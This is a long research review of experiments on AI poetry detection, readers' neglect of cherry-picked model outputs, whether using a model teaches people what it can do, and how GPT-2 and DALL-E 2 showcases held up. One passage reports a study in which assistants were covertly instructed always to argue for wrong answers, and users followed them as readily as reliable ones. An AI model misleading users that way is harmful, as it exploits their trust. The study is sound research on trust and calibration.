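GPT-2's poems passed as the work of professional poets only when people had selected them, but poems by its successors mostly pass without selection. Porter and Machery (2024) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short poems in the style of ten well-known poets from Chaucer onwards, and used the first five poems it gave for each. More than 1,600 readers, few of whom read much poetry, judged whether a machine or the poet had written each poem. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Readers tended to find the machine's poems clearer and more pleasing, and took this as a sign of a human author.

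Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, found much the same in Czech, which makes up a tiny share of the text used to train most models. They gave GPT-4.5 the first part of a published poem, asked for another stanza, and used the output unchanged because they wanted to test the kind of text that would flood the internet with minimal human effort. The 126 readers identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time, and the more they liked a stanza, the less likely they were to be right.

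In *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026), the researchers coached GPT-4 in Hebrew poetry for seven months, criticising its drafts and asking for revisions. They then had it write 30 poems and selected 18, leaving out near-duplicates and aiming for a range of subjects. Most of the human help therefore came before the final poems were written. Fifty humanities students and graduates did no better than chance at telling the model's poems from human ones.

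Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, had six models write Japanese haiku. They kept only poems with the correct 5-7-5 rhythm and a suitable seasonal word, but did not otherwise select for quality. The 144 readers, students at Japanese universities, did no better than chance at recognising the haiku of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but recognised those of smaller, older models more often.

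| Experiment | Model | How the researchers chose its poems | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and Mossink | GPT-2 | At random | 65.5% |
| Köbis and Mossink | GPT-2 | The best, by agreement | 53.7% |
| Porter and Machery | GPT-3.5 | The first five for each poet | 46.6% |
| Marklová and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | Unedited, with no choosing | 45.8% |
| Tohar and colleagues | GPT-4, after coaching | 18 of 30, for variety | 51% |
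| Oddi and colleagues | GPT-5 | Any with the correct form | 49.3% |
| Oddi and colleagues | LLaMA-2 | Any with the correct form | 67.0% |

These experiments differ in language, readers and type of poem, so the table gives only a rough picture of progress. The human poems were also selected. Oddi and colleagues took theirs from prize-winning contest entries, and professional poets throw away bad drafts before anyone sees them. The 49.3% figure therefore understates the performance of a model that matches prize-winning haiku with its ordinary output.

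Selection affects a test most when some of a model's outputs would pass and others would fail, as with GPT-2's short poems. A model whose first attempt passes gains little from selection on such a test, although its poems may still vary a good deal in quality. Even among the haiku, readers were fairly good at recognising a few and consistently misjudged a few others, so anyone picking by hand could still have raised or lowered the result. Selection probably no longer affects whether a short poem seems human, but the models of 2026 still succeed on some attempts and fail on many in harder work such as long software projects, so it greatly affects whether a model seems able to do an engineer's job.

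### Do people allow for the choosing?

Readers in the poetry experiments only had to react to the poems they were shown. Somebody looking at a developer's showcase should also think about the outputs the developer left out. Experiments on money and numbers suggest that many people don't consider what has been left out, even when they have everything they need to do so.

In the main experiment of *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), a computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Participants first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every other number on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three, and hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly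 before starting.

Suppose the first number is 130 and the participant guesses "above". The computer then shows 150, 110 and 70, and hides two numbers. The four visible numbers average 115. But each hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, so counting both at their average of 70 lowers the estimate to 100. About 60% of participants usually gave either exactly the right answer or exactly the average of the visible numbers, which ignores the hidden ones.

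Most of the people who made the error seem not to have thought of the hidden numbers. An on-screen reminder to consider them cut the error by about half. Enke found that harder arithmetic made people more likely to forget the hidden numbers, even when accounting for them was no harder. A reader busy following nine paragraphs about unicorns may similarly forget the outputs that weren't shown.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, tested the same weakness with investments. A project succeeded if three numbers, each drawn from 1 to 10, added up to at least 22. Investors saw one of the three numbers and the results of only those earlier projects that someone had funded. Of all possible projects, 16.5% succeed. If earlier investors funded projects only after seeing an 8 or higher, 36% of the projects on record would succeed. Participants had a full description of how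 the records arose, but they still relied heavily on them and invested too readily. The great majority were at least partly naive about the selection. Simplifying the process reduced the error, but much of it remained.

The error also grew when Barron and colleagues replaced one in three human investors with a computer that made the best possible choices. Better choices make the record look better, which misleads a naive reader more. By the same logic, a developer whose staff are good at judging prose will mislead such a reader more than one whose staff select outputs carelessly, even if both make the same number of attempts.

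Advertising is closer to a developer's showcase. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, confirmed that investment companies advertise their better funds, with the median advertised fund ranking at or above the 79th percentile for performance. When they showed advertisements to novice investors and finance professionals, both groups treated the advertised results as typical unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In another experiment, a simple cue about the funds from which the advertised ones were chosen corrected the mistake for a large, well-known company. Koehler and Mercer concluded that people understand selection well enough but tend not to think about it.

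The wording of a warning seems to matter. American rules require a caution beside a fund's past returns, but seven experiments in *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) found that it does not stop investors from expecting a winning streak to continue. A general note that samples "may not be representative" could fail in the same way. OpenAI's attempt counts for GPT-2 were closer to the cue that worked for Koehler and Mercer, because the counts drew attention to the outputs that OpenAI had discarded. However, people who read the unicorn story in a newspaper often did not see the count.

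People are also too trusting when information is withheld. In theory, readers should assume the worst of a developer that does not disclose how many attempts it made. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this kind of reasoning in a game where a sender knew the quality of something and could either reveal it truthfully to a receiver or say nothing. Senders revealed good quality and kept quiet about bad quality. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In an earlier version of the work, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that receivers judged better when they could see how often senders disclosed at each level of quality.

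None of these experiments used AI outputs, so it is unclear how far their results apply to generative models. The results probably understate the problem in one respect, because Enke's participants knew the selection rule and the possible values, so anyone who considered the hidden numbers could work out the correct answer. Readers of a showcase rarely know the rule and have little idea how much a model's outputs vary. They also get no feedback while the model is private.

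Other differences could make readers less likely to overrate selected outputs. People have little reason to distrust a computer that shows them numbers, but they may well distrust a company promoting its own product. Zhang and Marcus noticed without any reminder that GPT-2's published texts had been selected. Readers may also give lower ratings to text they know a machine wrote. Marklová and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed came from AI, although the AI stanzas were rated at least as highly as the human ones on average. But Köbis and Mossink found that telling readers which poem was GPT-2's made no detectable difference to their choices. If such a prejudice exists, it could cancel part of the error from selection, or even outweigh it.

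A count of attempts beside each sample should help some readers judge it, though many others will probably ignore the count. A sample without one will probably look more typical than it is.

### What detection and credibility tests leave out

Telling machine text from human text is a different skill from knowing what a model can do. A reader might recognise every GPT-2 poem by its style without knowing whether the model can add, while someone who recognised none might still know that it invents facts. GPT-2 wrote the fluent unicorn story but got Marcus's sums about cookies wrong, a weakness readers could not have discovered from its poems, however many they read.

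Detection tests may not measure how well readers know a machine's style. In the haiku study, readers' ratings of a poem predicted well whether they thought a human had written it, but hardly predicted whether they were right. A test of this kind partly measures which poems people like, because they assume they will prefer human work.

The result also depends on the human writing used for comparison and the settings used to generate the text. Köbis and Mossink compared GPT-2's poems with those of amateurs in their first study and famous poets in their second. Solaiman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found machine text harder to spot when the program chose only from the most likely words, as OpenAI's program did for the GPT-2 showcase, than when it chose freely. The restricted text was easier for software to detect. A statement that people "cannot tell the difference"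 therefore needs to specify the human writers, the readers and the settings as well as the model.

Credibility tests are more useful than authorship tests for judging risk, because a propagandist mainly needs readers to believe a story. But readers who forgive errors in a plausible story are poor judges of the model's accuracy. Neither kind of test shows how hard a model is to reproduce. Most importantly, neither measures readers' estimates of how often the model would do as well again, which is the belief that a selected sample is most likely to distort.

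### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure that belief directly without access to any withheld model. They would need two open models, one that meets a fixed standard on about 10% of attempts and one that does so on about 50%. Each model would answer 20 prompts 25 times, and a panel that did not know which model had written what would judge every answer. The researchers would then know each model's success rate, and could show different readers different evidence about it:

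| What readers see | What their estimates would show |
|---|---|
| A description of the model and no outputs | What people expect beforehand |
| One random output for each prompt | What they learn from typical outputs |
| The best of 25 for each prompt, unlabelled | How far a bare showcase moves them |
| The best of 25, labelled as such | Whether they allow for the choosing |
| The best of 25, with the number of the 25 that met the standard | Whether a fuller label corrects them |

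Each reader would see one kind of evidence about one model and estimate how many of its next 100 attempts would meet the standard. The researchers should pay for accurate estimates, so that careless answers are not mistaken for neglect. If estimates typically vary by about 30 points from reader to reader, 140 people per group, or about 1,400 in all, would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference.

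The best of 25 outputs looks much the same from a weak model as from a strong one, so readers who see only that output should estimate similar success rates for both models. If a plain "best of 25" label lowers their estimates, they are making some allowance for selection. If readers who learn that only three of 25 outputs met the standard still predict 50 successes in 100, even a complete and accurate label would not be enough to correct their estimates.

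One more group would test the objection that developers also choose their prompts. These readers would see only first attempts, truthfully labelled, but from the eight of the 20 prompts on which the model did best.

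## Whether using a model teaches people what it can do

Zhang wanted people to have GPT-2 so that they would learn to doubt machine-written text, and OpenAI later defended iterative deployment as a way to educate the public. Both arguments depend on people judging a model better once they have used it. Researchers can test this by asking people what a model will do and comparing their answers with what it does. So far the evidence suggests that use alone teaches people rather little, and that they learn more when somebody tells them whether the model was right.

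### Forecasting a model's success

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players see a question, such as the capital of France or the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe, and enter the probability that GPT-4 will answer it correctly. Carlini, a security researcher, suspected that most people who spoke confidently about the limits of language models did not know what current ones could do.

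The game scores each answer by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to what actually happened. A player who gives a 90% chance that GPT-4 will succeed gets a loss of 0.11 if it does and 2.30 if it fails. Answering 50% always gives a loss of 0.69. A results page from Carlini lists other players' average loss on 28 questions. It was worse than 0.69 on 26 of them and averaged about 1.40 across all 28, so as a group the players would have scored better by leaving every answer at 50%.

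This result is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems, because log loss penalizes false certainty very heavily. If one player in five gave a probability of only 0.1% to something that happened, the average loss would be 1.38 even if everyone else was perfect. The questions may also be unusually hard to predict, since Carlini invited players to submit ones that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses. The results page does not separate players who had used GPT-4 from those who hadn't. The game therefore shows that some people who cared enough to play held confident false beliefs about GPT-4, but not whether using it would have corrected those beliefs.

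### What people infer from one answer

Someone who tries a model sees how it handles a few questions and has to guess how it would handle others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this guess. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

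For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model did on one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When their estimates did change, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict fairly well. People who saw a model fail an easy question tended to lose confidence in it on a hard one, which is a reasonable way to judge a person.

Language models often break this pattern. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, solved an economics problem and then got a short sum wrong. It kept track of which positions the players held in one football match, but failed an almost identically worded problem. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made people more confident about the second.

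A more capable model can be worse to use if its successes lead people to trust it on questions it gets wrong. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with single-variable problems too, and so may end up with more wrong answers than a user of the first model.

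To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the person's estimate that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how much a mistaken answer matters. With α = 1, which suits someone who would use a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models. With α = 99, which suits someone who insists on 99% confidence, it had the worst.

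The second result is less certain than the first. At α = 99, the score is roughly the average doubt people felt about questions the model would get wrong, and it was 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best of the other models. A gap that small, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, could be due to chance. The scores suggest that people gave a model about a 60% chance of success on questions it would get wrong, whichever model it was. Vafa and colleagues also used a statistical model of people's beliefs for this step, and each participant saw only one answer before guessing, so longer use might teach people more.

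*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that using a model teaches people what it can do. Its participants expected an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. In a staged release, people who read a good story written by a model may therefore expect it to be good at arithmetic too, and some will still expect this after trying the model.

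### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A third method compares people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

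Participants could barely tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Given one of each, with the models' normal explanations, they put more confidence in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. When explanations included "I am not sure" in cases where the model's own probability was low, people's confidence matched the answers' actual accuracy more closely.

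On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. Some of this can be explained by the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right, and even someone who knew how accurate these models usually were would have looked overconfident. Participants' failure to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain away, although most of them knew little about the subjects, and a specialist would presumably do better.

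### Predicting what an AI will choose

By January 2025 the public had been able to use ChatGPT for more than two years. That month, 300 Americans made choices in nine small economic problems with real money at stake, in a study reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026). They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when acting for a human user in the same problems. They saw the exact instructions that the chatbot, GPT-4o, had received, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the true figure.

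| Problem | Participants' own average | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens out of 100 risked on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens out of 100 given to a stranger | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

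(In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by refusing to cooperate, but both do worse if both refuse.)

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. GPT-4o was more generous than participants expected in the giving problems and far less cooperative in the dilemma, so they could not have corrected their predictions by assuming that AI is always nicer or always more selfish than people.

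Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI. They were all predicting the same figure, so their own generosity should have made no difference. Yet those who gave the stranger ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other humans' choices, they projected about as much, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Assuming that others are like oneself therefore works much better for predicting people than for predicting GPT-4o.

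Participants reported using generative AI on two days in a typical week on average, and the more experienced ones did not predict more accurately, so lack of access can't explain these mistakes. A more likely explanation is that ordinary use seldom produces the relevant evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and emails learns nothing about how it would gamble, so they assume it would gamble as they would. About 11% of participants copied text from the page, perhaps to put the question to a chatbot, and excluding them made the group's predictions less accurate. This fits that explanation, and trying the actual task may teach people more about what a model will do than months of general use.

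The experiment's payments and main results were based on GPT-4o alone, though the researchers also gave the problems to three other models for supplementary analyses. GPT-4o had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and participants did not know which model it was. He and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. The experiment also tested beliefs about how an AI behaves, and someone could be wrong about that while knowing quite well which tasks it can do.

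### What feedback adds

If people don't learn from ordinary use because they never find out when they are wrong, telling them should help. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. Each of 254 Czech speakers read 17 pairs of short texts, with one text in each pair by a human and the other by GPT-4o, and tried to pick out the human one. A random half learned after each pair whether they had been right.

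The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and improved as it went along, while the group without it was right 55.4% of the time and did not improve. People without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, doing worse than guessing. They tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Feedback weakened this habit and largely removed the false confidence.

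How often participants used AI in daily life did not predict their accuracy in either group. Seeing 17 pairs with the right answers attached improved accuracy, which months of ordinary use apparently had not done. The pattern is similar when people decide whether to believe a model.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss hard two-choice questions with an AI assistant. Without telling participants, they instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the reliable assistant and 48% for the unreliable one, so people followed an assistant that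 was always wrong at least as readily as one that was always right.

These participants used the model in conversations of up to five minutes and learned nothing about whether to trust it. They could hardly have learned, because they did not know the answers to the questions. Real assistants are rarely wrong every time, and five conversations give people little experience with a model. But like these participants, many people ask chatbots questions whose answers they cannot check.

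This suggests that people should learn more about a model's abilities from using it in some fields than in others. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code runs, while someone who asks for medical or legal advice may never find out whether it was sound. If so, wide access would improve public judgement most for models' programming ability, but only among people who program. People who worry that the public underestimates models think the gap is largest in programming.

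People learn slowly even from good feedback. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured how far people changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy after seeing it succeed or fail. They moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have according to probability theory. Where the evidence justified raising an estimate from 50% to 60%, a typical participant would have raised it to about 55%. Outputs without any feedback may mislead people. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people who had only a chatbot's outputs to go on became worse at predicting how it would behave, but a display of the model's internal activity did help.

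### Writers who changed their minds

Feedback can also correct a belief that AI is weak. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared 28 writers, nearly all from American creative writing programmes, with three language models. The writers and models wrote short passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, and the writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing who wrote them. They preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from a prompt. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases.

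Some of the 21 writers who gave interviews afterwards said they had reconsidered what AI could do, and many no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing. The evidence is weak because the interviews had no control group and followed an unpleasant surprise. Some writers may now overestimate what AI can do.

The preference figures are more solid, and they fit the argument that public products leave people unaware of what stronger models can do. A writer who had judged AI by its response to an ordinary prompt would have been largely right about that kind of output but wrong about a specially trained model. More time with an ordinary chatbot might only have confirmed the mistake. The writers changed their minds because they made a fair comparison with the stronger model's work and then learned which text the model had written.

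### Familiarity without suspicion

Zhang's comparison with Photoshop implies that people who know how easily a machine can write will start to doubt what they read. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. In the study, 647 Americans imagined receiving an email and rated the sender. They thought less of the sender when they knew the sender had used AI. But when AI wasn't mentioned, they rated the sender almost the same as when they knew a human had written the whole email, even though 46% of them had used AI to write messages in the past two weeks.

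The possibility apparently did not occur to them, much as Enke's participants forgot the hidden numbers. Evidently, people can know about a tool, and even use it, without thinking of it at the right moment. But the emails were imaginary and nothing depended on the ratings, so people reading political comments from strangers may be more alert.

### What surveys of users cannot show

Opinion surveys are the cheapest way to study public beliefs about AI and can cover a representative sample, but many of their questions have no known answer to score responses against. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 how likely it was that some AI system could already feel or perceive. The median answer was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. Nobody can say which group was closer to the truth,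 so the survey measures people's opinions rather than how well they understand AI.

Even when a question has a correct answer, a survey comparing users with non-users can't show that use made the difference. Suppose daily users were better at predicting what a chatbot can do. They may have learned from using it, or they may have started using it because they already understood what it was good for. Their jobs or education could also explain both their use and their accuracy. People disappointed by a chatbot also tend to stop using it, so the remaining users have an unusually high opinion of it.

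The same problem affects studies that found experience makes no difference, including those by He and colleagues and Milička and colleagues. Both asked people about their past use rather than assigning it. If heavy users tend to be more credulous to begin with, the comparison could hide what they learn from use. These findings are evidence against a large benefit from ordinary use, but they do not rule out a modest one.

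### When the description comes first

Only random assignment can separate the effect of using a model from differences between people who choose to use one and people who don't. Several experiments come close to testing this effect but don't measure people's judgement of what the model can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who did not. Both groups were overconfident in their own answers, though those with access were less so, but this was not a measure of their confidence in the model's abilities. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) measured people's feelings about AI in daily life, which hardly changed over the experiment, whether or not they had worked with a model.

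Other experiments varied what people learned about AI without testing the effect of use. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an interactive lesson on how developers train language models raised people's self-rated scores on an AI literacy scale from 51.4 to 55.2, compared with a control group. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that a message about what AI is can change what people believe about its mind. Extra information had less effect in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), where people who received it estimated an AI's overall accuracy at 68.2 out of 100, compared with 67.0 among those who didn't.

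The closest experiment to a staged release is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026). Its 162 participants read a page giving the name, release year and ability scores of the model they were supposedly about to use. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a stronger model than the one they got, and the rest read about a weaker one. They then used the model for three tasks: generating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms.

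Before starting, people who expected the stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected the weaker one rated it at 4.79. After they used the model, the two groups' ratings were closer but still differed, and the description affected frequent chatbot users no less than others. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, not on how it was described. Changes in people's ratings depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had come to feel working with it, and not on the quality of the work.

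So a developer's showcase or warning may keep influencing people's opinions after they have tried the model themselves. This would help explain why some of the reporters who tried GPT-2 in 2019, after OpenAI had told them it might be dangerous, still exaggerated what it could do. But the participants in this experiment used the model only briefly, and they gave general impressions rather than predictions that could be checked. The difference might have disappeared after a month of use.

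### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave a model to some people, let others only read about it, and then scored both groups' predictions of what it could do. Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers would choose a model that few people had tried and run it 25 times on each of 40 tasks to measure its success rates. All participants would read the developer's announcement, including its selected outputs, and estimate those rates.

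The researchers would then randomly assign people to four groups for an hour. One would read news coverage of the model, and another would use it freely. A third would use it and learn after each attempt whether the output met the standard. The fourth would read the record of a session from the third group, including the feedback, without using the model. Everyone would estimate the success rates again that day and a month later, including for kinds of task that nobody had tried. The comparison should include people who barely used the model, because those who persist may differ from those who give up. If people's average errors vary by about 12 points, 90 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of five points.

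Zhang and OpenAI should both expect the free users to do better than the people who read the news. If the fourth group did as well as the third, access would be useful for the evidence it provides rather than the experience of using the model. A developer could in principle supply that evidence without releasing the model, provided that somebody else chose the tasks.

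## How earlier claims held up once people had access

Nobody has run that experiment, but past releases offer a rougher test. Between 2019 and 2025, several developers showed the public selected results from a model and later released that model or a related one. Outsiders could then compare their first impressions with what the released model could do.

### Two student copies of GPT-2

Within about six months of the GPT-2 announcement, two student projects had tried to reproduce the model, with very different results.

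Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced the first copy in June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the project had taken him about 200 hours and cost €600 to €800. He had never worked before with transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, or with TPUs, Google's chips for training such networks. The training took about a week on a large cluster of TPUs, which Google lent him free under a research programme. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

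With OpenAI's help, Leahy then found that his copy was much worse than the original. He compared their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. OpenAI's technical paper has the matching figures for the smallest GPT-2.

| Test text | Full GPT-2 | Smallest GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) | 18.67 | 29.41 | 43.79 |
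| Passages from novels (LAMBADA) | 8.63 | 35.13 | 109.47 |
| Newspaper text (Penn Treebank) | 36.51 | 65.85 | 202.29 |

Leahy's copy of GPT-2 had as many parameters as the full model but did worse than the small version that anyone could already download. He explained in *Addendum* that he had let test material mix with his training data, and had assumed that similar code and hardware would give a similar model. He kept the copy private, partly because somebody might still use it as a shortcut to a better one. OpenAI reported in August that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but it gave no scores for their models, and some may have been as weak as Leahy's.

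The second copy came much closer to GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had built and published it. The students collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended, as OpenAI had done, and adapted the published code of Grover, the fake-news generator. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again supplied the computing. Gokaslan and colleagues reported "similar perplexities over most datasets" to GPT-2's, although they could not get OpenAI to clarify how it ran its tests.

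Gokaslan and colleagues also published an essay their model wrote from OpenAI's recycling prompt. The essay attacks recycling at the start and recommends it by the end. OpenAI had needed 25 attempts to get its own essay from that prompt, but Gokaslan and colleagues did not report how many they made, so comparing the two essays can't show which model wrote better.

GPT-2 was easier to rebuild than readers would have guessed from headlines about a model too dangerous to release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the work was so easy to replicate that staged release had not been particularly useful, except perhaps as a precedent. By August, Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. But the Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2 could build on Grover's code, which was not yet available in February. OpenAI had claimed only that its strategy would initially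 limit who copied GPT-2, and the public did wait about six months for a comparable model.

The cost of training has since fallen sharply. Willison (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000, and that by January 2026 a better-scoring model cost about $73 to train. Both figures cover a single successful run and exclude salaries and failed attempts.

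### What the monitoring of GPT-2 could see

Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might abuse GPT-2 into three groups: those with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded teams such as those working for governments. OpenAI monitored public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. People there who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little understanding of the technology, and very few stated an explicit plan. By November OpenAI had seen talk of spam and phishing, but nobody writing code for it.

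That is decent evidence about the first group and some evidence about the second, but little about the third, which Solaiman and colleagues thought the most likely to have both the means and the motive. OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking such teams, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Its finding of no misuse therefore covered only the places it could search.

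Even if nobody ever did serious harm with GPT-2, the concern behind the decision could still have been right about language models in general. Solaiman and colleagues expected that someone would eventually build a public service for producing text at scale, which would make misuse possible for unskilled people. OpenAI itself began selling access to such a service in 2020.

DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional, and it helped spread a false story about Ukraine's president buying yachts, which members of the US Congress repeated. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other outlets. They then began using a language model to rewrite the articles with a political slant, and revealed this by leaving some of the model's notes in the published text, including one that named OpenAI's GPT-3.

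In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used 22,889 articles to compare the site before and after it began using AI. Afterwards, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI, and covered a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators had changed other things at the same time, but the timing makes AI a likely cause of much of the increase.

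The DC Weekly case supports both sides of the 2019 argument. Delip Rao had objected that false news rarely needs good prose because much of it is copied, and DC Weekly relied on copied text for two years. The yacht story was carefully crafted fiction, and the many rewritten articles served mainly as a believable background for it. But AI did make the operation bigger, as OpenAI had feared.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* found that a Russian network was running uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines. This comes closest to the original worry about published weights, since no AI company could cut the network off. The operators of a Russian campaign in Latin America used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local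 employees who did not know whom they were working for seem to have produced much of the campaign's published research. OpenAI judged that another Russian campaign had reached relatively small audiences. Propagandists therefore did use generative models as people had feared in 2019, but they did so years later, with better models, and mostly to supplement older methods.

### DALL-E 2 and Imagen

OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Google announced Imagen a month later. Both companies introduced their models with pages of striking pictures chosen by staff. OpenAI gave people access gradually, and *A Friendly Face* (2023) dates the beta release to July. Google decided against a public demonstration.

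Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) ran an early outside test of DALL-E 2 after one of them got access, and reported it in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. They wrote 14 captions, intentionally much harder than the published examples, and looked at all ten pictures that DALL-E 2 made for each. Five captions produced at least one fully correct picture, but no caption produced ten. One caption asked for an elephant behind a tree, with its trunk showing on one side and its back legs on the other, and one of the ten pictures was right. Another asked for Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington did chin-ups, and none of the pictures was right.

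Marcus and colleagues pointed out that an artist looking for ideas can reasonably judge an image generator by its best picture out of ten or a hundred, but anyone who needs reliability can't. Two things limited what outsiders could learn. OpenAI's rules prohibited publishing photorealistic pictures of people who might be recognisable, so Marcus and colleagues had to repeat their request for a couple in the rain, this time as an oil painting. Ten pictures were also too few to give a precise success rate, as three runs of much the same caption produced six, five and two correct pictures.

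Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, ran a larger test with simpler captions. They combined 15 basic relations, such as "in", "under" and "helping", with randomly chosen objects or characters to make 75 captions, including "a teacup under a cylinder". They kept the first 18 pictures for each caption, 1,350 in all, and asked 169 people to mark the ones that matched. On average, people accepted only 22% of the pictures. The rate was 17% for relations between objects and 28% for relations involving a person, an animal or a robot.

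Acceptance varied widely by prompt. People accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman suspected that the first score was high because DALL-E 2 had seen many pictures of children with bowls. Random pairings are stranger than most real requests, so the 22% average is probably too low for ordinary users' captions. Even 11% is about two acceptable pictures in 18, so a company could easily have found a picture of the monkey and the iguana to show on its website.

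OpenAI had disclosed in its technical paper that DALL-E 2 had trouble with captions such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and tended to produce gibberish when generating signs. Few of the people who shared the pictures are likely to have read the paper.

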